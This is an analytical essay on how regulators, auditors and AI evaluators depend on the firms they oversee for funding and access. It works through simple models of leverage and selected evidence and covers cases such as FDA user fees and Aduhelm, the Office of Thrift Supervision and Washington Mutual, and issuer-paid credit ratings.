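# How safety overseers depend on the firms they oversee for money and access

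## What it means for an overseer to depend on a firm

In many industries whose products can injure people, an overseer outside the firm checks them. The overseer may be a government regulator, a public testing institute, or a private auditor or evaluator. It needs money for its staff and something to examine, and one or both often come from the firm it examines. A drug regulator may pay part of its reviewers' salaries out of fees from companies that want their medicines licensed. Those companies have a stake in its decisions, but it can refuse a licence until it has the data it wants. A government institute for AI testing may get all its money from the treasury and still see a new model before release only if the developer agrees.

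An overseer is independent to the extent that it can choose what to examine, reach a finding and publish it without the examined firm being able to prevent or punish it. An overseer depends on a firm for money when the firm's payments, or its choice of whom to pay, affect whether the overseer can keep operating. It depends on a firm for access when it can examine data, sites or models, or talk to staff, only as far as the firm allows.

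An overseer can depend on a firm for both money and access. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluations of the most capable AI models usually happen because the developer opts in to them or commissions and pays for them, and the developer controls the terms either way.

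Evaluators can also take part in an evaluation without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and earned co-authorship of the report, but no document shows that they ran a model. Evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computers, funding and model access were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues judge who controls a resource by whether the provider can withdraw it at its own discretion. By that criterion, an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant for as long as it runs, but only partly controls free computing credits from an AI company.

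### Independence on paper and in practice

No overseer is independent of everyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide on organising a nuclear regulator sets the goal of "effective independence" because every regulator works within its state's laws and budget. The guide allows a regulator's budget to include fees from the industry. It advises against letting the parts of government that promote nuclear power approve the budget, and against a budget that depends on fines. Relying on fines would encourage a regulator to be harsh rather than lenient, but its income would still depend on its own enforcement decisions.

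Such protections may be written into law but not followed in practice. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) scored 16 European regulators on both formal independence and independence in practice. The formal score was based on legal provisions such as terms of office, dismissal rules and the source of the budget. The practical score was based on signs such as how often staff moved between the agency and the outside, and how much outsiders influenced its decisions. The formal score explained about 5% of the variation in the practical score. Germany's financial regulator was more independent than its statute suggested, and Sweden's was less. The sample is small and the estimate is imprecise enough to miss a real link, but Maggetti (2007) had reached a compatible result by another method, finding that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient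 for independence in practice.

The formal index and the 16-agency comparison both concern independence from politicians, which limits their use here. An agency funded mainly by industry fees needs less from its minister, so those fees can make it more independent of government but also more dependent on firms for money.

### Capture, and what it takes to prove it

Regulatory capture is oversight that serves the regulated industry instead of the public it was set up to protect. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic source, argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Industries want the state to provide subsidies, keep out new rivals, restrain substitute products, and help fix prices. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.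 He also showed that in the early 1930s American states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads ran long hauls and so had less to fear from trucks.

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though it became the standard reference for the idea. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket praised the article but listed "Stigler overclaims" first among its weaknesses.

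The most thorough case against loose talk of capture comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Stigler had advised scholars to infer the purpose of a rule from who gains by it. The trouble is that nearly every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners will always turn one up. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone claims capture:

1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
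2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few famous cases of regulatory capture pass this test. Scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to keep the new federal railroad commission because it would come to share the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter records an interested party's prediction and is not evidence of what the commission then did. Moss and Carpenter describe a similar case in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book. Historians had blamed incumbent broadcasters for the US radio regulator's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927, but Moss and a co-author found no sign of improper pressure, and every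 major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

This standard matters a great deal for overseers that depend on industry fees or data. The fees create a motive for bending decisions, and relying on firms for data creates an opportunity, but neither shows that anyone did so. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on technically complex industries, where regulators have to get specialised information from the firms. The resulting regulation may favour industry even when the regulator is honestly pursuing the public interest, and it may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

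Carpenter and Moss admit that the strict standard will miss some real cases of capture. One kind is especially relevant to dependence. Suppose an evaluator softens a report because it fears losing its next contract, and the firm has done nothing to encourage the fear. The public has lost a warning, but the episode does not count as capture because the third condition requires action by the firm.

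### Leverage: when a finding can cost the overseer its living

A small model shows how that fear works. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an overseer has found something bad. Reporting it brings a benefit *b*, which might consist of professional pride, a reputation for rigour, or safety from blame later. Reporting also carries a probability *p* that the overseer loses a resource worth *V*. The overseer reports only when

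*b* > *p* × *V*.

Suppose the benefit of reporting a finding, *b*, is 2, and the overseer's income, *V*, is 10 and comes entirely from one firm. If the chance of retaliation, *p*, is 0.1, the expected loss is 1, so the overseer reports. At *p* = 0.2 the expected loss equals the benefit, and above that the overseer stays silent. A one-in-four chance of retaliation is therefore enough to suppress the finding. This can happen without anyone making a threat, because *p* is the overseer's own estimate.

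If the same income comes equally from ten firms, the examined firm can withdraw only its own share, so *V* is 1. Even if retaliation is certain, the overseer loses 1 by reporting and gains 2, so it always reports. This result assumes that the other nine firms stay. If each of the ten has a 0.3 chance of leaving an overseer with a reputation for harshness, the expected loss is 3 and the overseer again stays silent.

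The benefit *b* presumably grows with the gravity of the finding. If so, a firm's leverage mostly suppresses weak warnings. With *V* back at 10, the overseer reports a grave defect worth 8 to it until *p* reaches 0.8, but stops reporting a doubtful early sign worth 0.5 once *p* reaches 0.05.

An overseer can also depend on a firm for something other than money, such as access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure on outside assessors of AI models, who may avoid findings that would put their access to future models at risk, because that access depends on good relations with the developer. Each common safeguard acts on one term of the inequality.

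| Safeguard | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on the whole industry, owed whatever the overseer finds | lowers *p* | No firm can stop paying in response to a finding |
| Appropriation from the legislature | lowers *p* | The firm cannot cut the money itself, though it can lobby those who can |
| A third party assigns the overseer | lowers *p* | The firm cannot drop a harsh overseer at the next round |
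| Legal right of access | lowers *p* | A firm that shuts the overseer out breaks the law |
| Cap on income from any one client | lowers *V* | Losing that client becomes survivable |
| Duty to publish, with penalties for concealment | raises *b* | Reporting now also spares the overseer a penalty |

The cap is harder to apply in AI than elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions typically start to worry when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They add that so few companies build the most capable models that a specialist auditor may be unable to stay below that level. In the model, an auditor with three equal clients has a *V* of about 3.3 and stops reporting once *p* reaches 0.6. This is much better than a threshold of 0.2, but still well short of always reporting.

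### Selection: when the firm chooses what the overseer sees

Leverage affects the overseer's willingness to speak. But even a fearless overseer with a guaranteed income can still reach the wrong conclusion if the firm picks the evidence. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of a hidden defect, and the firm holds ten test records. If the defect exists, two of the records show it; otherwise, all ten are clean. The overseer reads five records and finds them all clean.

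How reassuring that is depends on who picked the five. If 180 of 900 such products have the defect and the overseer draws the records at random, the chance of missing both bad records in a defective product is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or 2/9. So 40 of the 180 defective products pass, along with all 720 sound ones. About 5% of the 760 products that pass are therefore defective.

When the firm picks which five records the overseer reads, it can always pick clean ones, because even a defective product has eight. All 180 defective products then pass along with the 720 sound ones, so the chance that a passing product is defective is still 180 in 900, or 20%. The records are genuine, but the overseer learns nothing from them about whether the product is defective. If it takes them for a fair sample, it will honestly announce a risk of 5% when the true risk is 20%.

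Choosing even one record at random helps. If the firm picks four records and the overseer draws the fifth from the remaining six, 120 defective products pass and the chance falls to about 14%. Asking for more records also helps, but only if the overseer asks for nearly all of them, because a firm with a defective product cannot produce nine clean records out of ten. The overseer also has to know that ten records exist. Brundage and colleagues propose measures of both kinds for AI companies. Auditors would sample logs at random and track a company's use of computing power to check whether it has built significant systems that nobody showed them.

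Brundage and colleagues would have auditors hold a firm's unjustified refusal of a random draw against it, as financial auditing standards already do. A refusal is weaker evidence of a defective product if firms with sound products also refuse often, for instance to protect trade secrets. If all 180 firms with defective products refuse and a quarter of the 720 others do, half of the refusals come from firms with defective products. If three quarters of the others refuse, that share falls to 25%, barely above the 20% of all firms that have defective products.

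A company can also select results before any record reaches the overseer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The paper calls this "evaluator capture", meaning the harm done when evaluators rely on evaluated companies for revenue. Selection seems a better description, because private trials let a company present its best result without putting any pressure on the people who run the leaderboard. If the scores of 27 equally good variants differed only by normally distributed noise, the top score would average about two standard deviations above their true level.

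An overseer can depend on a firm for both money and access, and fixing one does not fix the other. A levy protects the overseer's income, but the firm can still hand-pick the records the overseer sees. A right to draw records at random is of little use if the overseer won't publish its findings for fear of losing funding.

### Four questions for any arrangement

The same four questions apply to the money and the access an overseer receives: who can withdraw them, when, what they would lose by doing so, and whether they can do so because of something the overseer finds.

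An overseer sometimes depends on a party other than the firm it examines. A legislature, for example, can cut the overseer's appropriation, and a firm with no direct control over that budget may have allies among the legislators who vote on it.

Which findings are at risk depends on when the developer can withdraw access. If it can do so during an evaluation, it can stop the evaluator from following up a worrying result. Partly for this reason, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside AI companies, recommends agreeing clear access rights in advance. If the developer can only decline the next review, it has to let the current one finish, although the evaluator may already be thinking about the next.

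How much the firm would lose by withholding money or access limits *p*. A company that needs a licence cannot apply for one without paying the fee, but a developer that stops inviting a volunteer evaluator may lose only some goodwill.

The last question distinguishes income that is merely insecure from income that could compromise the overseer's judgment. Across-the-board budget cuts hurt an overseer but give it no reason to suppress a particular report. An overseer does have such a reason if the firm can decline to renew its contract, even if the fee is fixed. Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor's pay should not depend on the result of the audit, but that the auditor may still believe future work depends on it.

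## Fees paid by the firms under review: drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must judge a new medicine safe and effective before a company can sell it in the United States. Drug companies now pay for most of this work through user fees, which are charges on a firm for a particular application, review or licence. Congress introduced the fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) to shorten long waits for a decision. Critics say the fees let the industry buy influence over its regulator, while defenders say they pay for enough staff to do the job. How much influence the fees give companies depends on the payment rules.

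### What companies pay and what they get

In fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the FDA charges $4,600,753 to review a drug application that requires clinical data, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. An application that doesn't require clinical data costs half as much. After approval, the company also pays an annual programme fee of $416,857 for each product, up to five products per application. Both fees are slightly lower than in fiscal year 2026.

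Many applicants pay nothing for the review. The FDA exempts most drugs for rare diseases and can waive the fee for a small company's first application. In fiscal 2025 it collected the equivalent of 68 full application fees and did not collect another 51, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Even so, fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion that the agency spent on drug review that year. In 1993 they covered 7%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). Fees make up a smaller share of the FDA's whole budget, about 46% in 2023, because the agency also regulates food and many other products.

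In return for the fees, the FDA accepts deadlines. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it usually aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six, counted from the end of a 60-day filing check. The FDA can also meet a deadline by refusing the drug in a "complete response letter" that lists the faults. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones were approved in the first round, by the FDA's preliminary count.

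The fees are supposed to add to public money, not replace it. By law, the FDA may collect and spend them only if its general appropriation, and the part of it spent on drug review, stay at or above their 1997 levels, adjusted for inflation. Congress must also specify the amount of the fees in each year's appropriation act. In 2025 the minimum for drug review was $288 million and the FDA spent $399 million of its appropriation, so that spending could have fallen by 28% before the agency lost the right to its fees. The general appropriation could have fallen by 55%. Because the minimums rise with inflation but not with workload, the fee share could climb from 7% to 77% without anyone breaking the rule.

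The FDA's power to collect fees expires every five years. Before Congress passes a law to renew it, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out deadlines and other promises. The current authority expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA published the proposed letter for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026 and must send it to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). In November 2026 an FDA official said the midterm elections would probably not affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

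### Where the leverage lies

A single applicant has almost no financial hold over the FDA. The company pays its fee when it submits an application, and the FDA keeps the money if it rejects the drug. The company can then resubmit without paying again, so the FDA does not earn a second fee by refusing. The one exception is that the FDA refunds 75% of the fee, about $3.5 million at current rates, if it declines to accept an application for review. That is roughly 0.2% of the yearly fee target, and it's hard to believe that anyone at the FDA would accept a bad application to keep the money.

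The programme fee looks more worrying, because only approved products pay it and it brings in four-fifths of the revenue. But an extra approval does not raise the total the FDA aims to collect. The law sets that revenue target first, and the FDA then divides it among the products it expects to charge, which comes to $416,857 a year for each. With about 2,800 paying products in 2025, one more would have cut the fee for each by around $150. The target does rise with workload, through an adjustment for sustained growth in submissions.

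The industry as a whole is in a much stronger position because it helps write the terms, which Congress has generally accepted unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA also consults patients and consumer groups, but far less. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, counted 127 negotiating sessions with the industry for the latest letter, while the FDA held seven consultation meetings with other groups. At the sixth, the FDA presented the proposed agreement, and participants raised concerns about public health outcomes and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). The seventh lasted half an hour and confirmed that the FDA and the industry had finished negotiating (FDA, 2026).

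The bargaining covers both how fast the FDA must work and what it may spend the money on. At first, fees could pay only for work between a company's application and the FDA's decision, so they sped drugs to market but could not fund safety monitoring afterwards. This restriction could tilt the agency's effort towards approval even if no individual decision was corrupt. In later renewals, Congress allowed the fees to fund work on drug development and eventually safety monitoring after approval.

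The proposed letter comes closer to the decisions themselves. Under it, an outside contractor would study first-round reviews and recommend ways of "reducing complete responses", meaning refusals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that many refusals concern drugs the FDA later approves, and that manufacturing faults are a leading cause. Meetings before submission could fix such faults, which would lower the refusal rate and get the same drugs to patients sooner. But the rate would also fall if reviewers lowered their standards, and the figure alone wouldn't show which had happened.

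The industry's threat to walk away is not very credible, though. Companies would be badly hurt if reviewers lost their jobs and applications piled up, and both the Chamber and BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association that calls itself a lead negotiator of the letter, want a prompt renewal. In the terms of the earlier model, an FDA reviewer who refuses one drug faces a *p* close to zero. The industry's influence comes from the negotiations every five years, where it can ask for faster or more accommodating reviews of every drug at once.

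### Drugs approved just before a deadline

No law forces the FDA to meet its review deadlines, but Congress had tied the renewal of the agency's fees to its record in meeting them, KFF Health News reported in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*. If the deadlines damage safety, drugs that the FDA approves at the last minute should have a worse safety record later. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested this in *Drug-review deadlines and safety problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine.

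The study covered 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. The agency approved 97 of them in the two months before the deadline, and 14% of those were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. The same was true of 3% of the other 216. According to CTV News, the last-minute approvals included the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, which damaged livers.

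The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, also said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That is hard to reconcile with the study, which found only 31% of approvals in that period. The study's result depends on sorting drugs by date, so errors in the dates could have produced it.

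KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter conceded the FDA had found real mistakes, but said the agency's own records also had errors. With corrections and an extra year of data, 15% of 88 drugs approved just before their deadlines had severe problems, against 5% of 226 others. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the same figures. The association remains, but the implied odds ratio falls to a little over 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 8 by a rough calculation. The interval is wide because the comparison rests on about two dozen drugs with severe problems. If the deadlines caused all of the difference, they account for about nine such drugs in thirteen years.

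The deadlines may not have caused all of the difference. Difficult applications take longer, so drugs still under review near the deadline may have been riskier from the start. The comparison group includes drugs that ran past their deadlines, which were presumably difficult too, but also easy cases that the FDA settled early. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, insisted that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse.

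Later research has not settled the matter. Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar association in 2012, but Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed their analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Two studies from 2008 examined whether faster reviews were linked to more reports of serious side effects. Mary Olson, in *The risk we bear*, found that they were, while Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, found no significant link.

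The most useful later study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017), separates speed from deadline pressure. It followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved close to the deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the rest. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of those with longer reviews. Quick reviews probably go to the clearest cases, so this doesn't show that haste improves safety. Still, the pattern is more consistent with a problem of doubts left unresolved at the last minute than with a problem of speed in general.

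The fees and the review deadlines are separate parts of the bargain. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued that relying more on staff and less on deadlines would give the same efficiency without the added risk, as Psychiatric Times reported. The proposed letter moves slightly in that direction. It would let the FDA extend a review deadline once at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Reviewers may not feel free to use the extension, however, because the same letter includes a request for advice on reducing extensions.

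### Fee shares in other countries

Other drug regulators rely on fees even more heavily. The BMJ's *Are drug regulators sufficiently independent from the companies they regulate?* summarises a 2022 investigation by the journalist Maryanne Demasi, who questioned six agencies. Industry fees supplied 89% of the European Medicines Agency's budget, up from 20% in 1995, and 96% of the budget of Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration. Demasi put the figure for Britain's MHRA at 86%. The FDA's current 77% covers drug review alone, so it isn't strictly comparable with these figures.

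The Australian agency firmly denies that its funding is a conflict of interest, but critics quoted in the BMJ's investigation disagree. The investigation also found that the agency approved more than nine in ten company applications in 2020–21. That rate alone is weak evidence of bias, because companies that expect a refusal may never apply, and many drugs reach Australia after other regulators have examined them.

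A fee percentage shows what share of an agency's income a government would have to replace if it stopped charging companies. It does not measure how much leverage the companies have. An agency that takes 96% of its income from compulsory fees may be less exposed to pressure than one that takes 30% from clients who are free to leave, as some of the firms in the next section are.

### Aduhelm

Critics of the fees often cite Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen. Danny Finley notes in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* that many experts blame the drug's approval on corporate capture.

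Biogen stopped both late-stage trials of its drug Aduhelm in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Fuller data later showed a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could count as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven voted no, and none voted yes. The FDA still approved Aduhelm in June 2021, through accelerated approval, which lets it rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The measure it used was the drug's removal of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. Biogen set a list price of $56,000 a year, Medicare refused to pay for most patients, and the company abandoned the drug in 2024.

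The FDA would have lost no money by refusing Aduhelm, so the fees gave it no direct financial reason to approve the drug. The deadline is a more plausible explanation. The FDA approved Aduhelm on the day of its deadline, which it had already extended by three months, and this timing fits the pattern in Carpenter's data. But the FDA could also have met the deadline by refusing the drug, and its advisers had given it ample grounds to do so.

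A third possibility is that years of fee-funded meetings had made the agency too friendly with companies. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a 2022 report by the staff of two House committees, found that FDA officials had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had prepared a joint briefing document with the company for the advisers. This is the most damaging evidence in the case, but it doesn't show that the fees caused the closeness.

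The European comparison counts against the fee explanation. In December 2021 the European Medicines Agency's expert committee looked at the same two trials and recommended refusal, although the agency got about nine-tenths of its budget from industry. The FDA's statistical reviewer, whose programme was funded mostly by fees, had also objected to the drug. If fee income made regulators more likely to approve drugs, it did not do so reliably.

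Other causes explain the approval at least as well as fees do. Patients had no drug that slowed the disease, and the largest American charity for them campaigned for approval. Senior FDA officials believed in the plaque theory, and American law let them act on that belief. By Carpenter and Moss's strict test, Biogen certainly took deliberate action to win approval, but nobody has shown that fees made that action work.

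Finley's other example is similar. The company behind Elevidys, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, ran a late-stage trial that missed its main goal. FDA reviewers found no satisfactory evidence for treating all ages, but a senior official overruled them and approved the broader use. The agency later narrowed the approval after two teenagers died of liver failure. In both cases, superiors overruled reviewers who had put an unwelcome finding in writing, and changing who pays the reviewers would not have prevented that.

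### Pressure from the industry and from politicians

The fees sped up drug approval, as Congress intended. In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and other countries were first to approve 70% of new medicines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, and the United States is first to approve about 70% of new medicines. The Chamber is a business lobby and compares an average with a median, but the improvement is too large to be an artefact. Finley, a critic of the fees, agrees that they helped to clear the backlog. Slow reviews also harm patients, and counts of withdrawals and black box warnings leave out those who die waiting for a good drug.

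In 2025 the presidential Make America Healthy Again Commission proposed abolishing the fees because of the risk of corporate capture. Lawyers at Womble Bond Dickinson replied, in the National Law Review's *The Cost of Free* (2025), that the commission had offered no clear alternative source of money. Their firm advises companies on such matters, but the figures support their objection. To replace the drug fees, Congress would have to raise its spending on drug review from about $400 million a year to $1.76 billion, more than four times as much. If it did not, the FDA would no longer depend on the industry for money, but it would lack most of its reviewers. The section on statutory funding covers whether general appropriations or a compulsory levy could do better.

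Finley argues that industry money exposes the FDA to industry influence without protecting it from political interference. The government laid off about 3,500 FDA employees in 2025, and the agency stops collecting new fees during a government shutdown. RAPS reported in July 2025 that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said he would like lower fees.

The fee agreement now reflects the administration's aims. Companies that run an early-stage trial in the United States would get half off the application fee, and only American companies could claim the small-business waiver. These ideas came from the government rather than the industry. The negotiating log in the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists an "America First" fee proposal from the agency. The industry therefore doesn't dictate all the terms, but the administration's influence hardly makes the FDA more independent.

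The financial records support part of Finley's argument. Staff time on drug review rose by 3% in fiscal 2025, to the equivalent of 5,153 full-time posts, so the layoffs had not yet severely weakened the programme. However, the proposed letter sets aside money to restaff it to its 2025 level, which suggests that it has since lost people. The agency also ended that year with $414 million in unspent fees, up from $297 million. Companies that disliked a decision could not take back the fees they had paid, but the fees could not stop the government from dismissing the staff they were meant to fund.

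## When firms choose and pay their own overseer: banks, ratings and pollution audits

Many American banks can change regulators, whereas a drug company cannot take its application to any American regulator other than the FDA. Companies that sell bonds choose who rates them, and in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. A firm that switches overseers takes its fees with it, so an overseer known for leniency can win those fees from a stricter rival.

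In the earlier model, choice raises *p*, the chance that a harsh finding costs the overseer its income. Choice also creates an incentive that was not in the model, because a lenient overseer may attract new clients as well as keep its old ones. Suppose strict supervision costs a bank 3 a year in lost profit, and changing regulators has a one-time cost of 2. If a rival agency is lax enough to spare the bank the whole 3, the bank recovers the cost of moving in eight months, and the strict agency can keep it only by becoming more lenient.

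Some people defend letting banks choose their supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) sets out the case that competition among supervisors limits political interference and lets a bank escape a tyrannical one. But a bank may also want to leave a supervisor that is right about it, and the agency loses just as much when that happens.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

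The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was the federal agency for thrifts, savings banks that lend mainly for housing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Both agencies got their money from "fees levied solely on the banks they regulate", a phrase quoted in *How Low Can You Go?* (Chopra, 2012). Some institutions could choose between regulators.

Washington Mutual was the biggest thrift, with about $300 billion in assets. It supplied 12% to 15% of the OTS's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Brundage and colleagues noted that other professions start to worry about a single client at around that share. The agency also competed for new clients. In March 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and moved from the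 OCC to the OTS. Countrywide executives later told the Washington Post that the OTS had presented itself as the less antagonistic regulator.

The Senate investigators found that OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but the agency did not make the bank fix its lending. The OTS kept the bank's rating at "fundamentally sound" until 2008. It also obstructed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and wanted to examine the bank for itself. The OTS's director, John Reich, called Washington Mutual his largest "constituent".

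Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Agarwal and colleagues note that it would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the bank.

The fees are not the only possible explanation for all this. The agency's leaders favoured light regulation on principle. The bank was also making money for most of the period, and one OTS examiner wrote that it was hard to justify more than nagging before the losses arrived. The OCC depended on fees too, yet Countrywide evidently found it harder to deal with than the OTS. Still, the case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than Aduhelm does, because a firm here could take its fees to another regulator, as Countrywide had just done. But the record lacks direct evidence that fear of losing the fees stopped the agency from acting.

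Congress abolished the OTS, which became part of the OCC on 21 July 2011, as Chopra notes. Granja and Leuz later used the closure to study the effects of supervision. They found that supervision can push banks to correct faults in management and lending, and that the banks then lent more, according to *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025).

Abolition removed one competitor, but banks still pay fees to their overseer and can still choose it. The OCC charges the banks it supervises. It cut its rates in September 2025 and kept the lower rates for 2026, according to *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*. A bank can still switch from a national charter to a state one. JPMorgan Chase moved its lead bank from a national to a state charter and back during the years that Agarwal and colleagues studied.

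### Do fees make bank supervisors lenient?

In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, Kisin and Manela (2014) reported that higher fees went with more lenient bank supervision. Simply comparing large banks with small ones couldn't isolate the effect of fees, because large banks pay more but also differ in almost everything else a supervisor looks at. Kisin and Manela instead used the fee schedules, in which a bank's fee rises with its assets but the rate per extra dollar changes abruptly at set thresholds. Nothing else about a bank should change abruptly there, so if the way supervision varies with bank size also changes at a threshold, the fee is probably the reason.

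Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same bank. A state-chartered bank has one supervisor of each kind, and the federal one is either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. They could do this because, under a 1994 law, the two supervisors take turns examining many of these banks at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months, so a bank in trouble cannot arrange to be examined by the softer one.

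The ratings run from 1, the best, to 5, and cover capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest for the management rating, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervisors, which suggests the tougher examiners made them admit to losses.

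Fees could explain the pattern. States charged these banks for supervision, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve did not, so only the state agency lost fee income when a bank switched to a national charter. But state and federal supervisors differ in many other ways, and the rotation shows that it matters which one examines a bank without showing why.

The study offers other explanations for this leniency. State supervisors were most lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests that they wanted to spare the local economy. They were also more lenient where they lacked money and skilled staff. The study found no support for the idea that they were seeking jobs at the banks. A poorly funded agency might be lenient because it is more afraid of losing a bank's fees, but its examiners might equally be overworked and miss problems.

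Stricter supervision also doesn't always serve the public better. Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to find banks that happened to draw a stricter supervisor early in the 2008 crisis. Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, a large effect given that only 3.4% of the banks in the sample failed. States whose supervisors were much softer than the federal ones had more bank failures and costlier ones, but this evidence is less reliable because those states may have had weaker banks to begin with.

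When strictly supervised banks failed, however, they closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. The saving was roughly 9% of the banks' assets, compared with an average loss of about 23%. Many of the extra failures were presumably banks that a more lenient supervisor would have allowed to stay open at the insurer's risk. But strict supervision also reduced lending in every loan category during a credit crisis. A state supervisor who is lenient with a bank in a slump may therefore be making a defensible choice, and may be doing so to help borrowers rather than the bank.

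The same study found that supervisors accurately predict most bank failures about a year ahead. This matches the case of Washington Mutual, where examiners had found the problems but the agency failed to act on them.

Henderson and Tung (2012), in *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, call banks' freedom to choose their overseer a race to the bottom and propose that examiners choose the banks instead, by bidding for them in an auction. A related proposal, in an article from the Cato Institute, would pay examiners bonuses tied to the value of a bank's debt and shares, and another bonus for taking over a failing bank at the right time. The bonuses would give examiners a reason to care whether the bank survives. But they could also replace one conflict of interest with another, because an examiner whose pay depends on a bank's share price has a reason to withhold bad news until the bonus is paid.

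### Issuer-paid credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors rely on ratings, and so do regulators in many countries. Yet the issuer (the company or bank that sells the bond) usually chooses and pays the agency.

Choice can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each make an unbiased estimate of a bond's quality, with independent, normally distributed errors of the same spread, and the issuer hires the one with the highest estimate. The published estimate will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With five agencies to choose from, the figure is 1.16. A ban on pressure from issuers would not remove this bias, because it arises without any pressure. If agencies also learn that issuers hire the generous ones, they may start to inflate their estimates deliberately.

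Two studies look for that second effect, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) summarise both in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different methods might explain a constant gap, but they less easily explain one that grows with the business at stake. However, an agency may also know more about its biggest clients and have private grounds for optimism.

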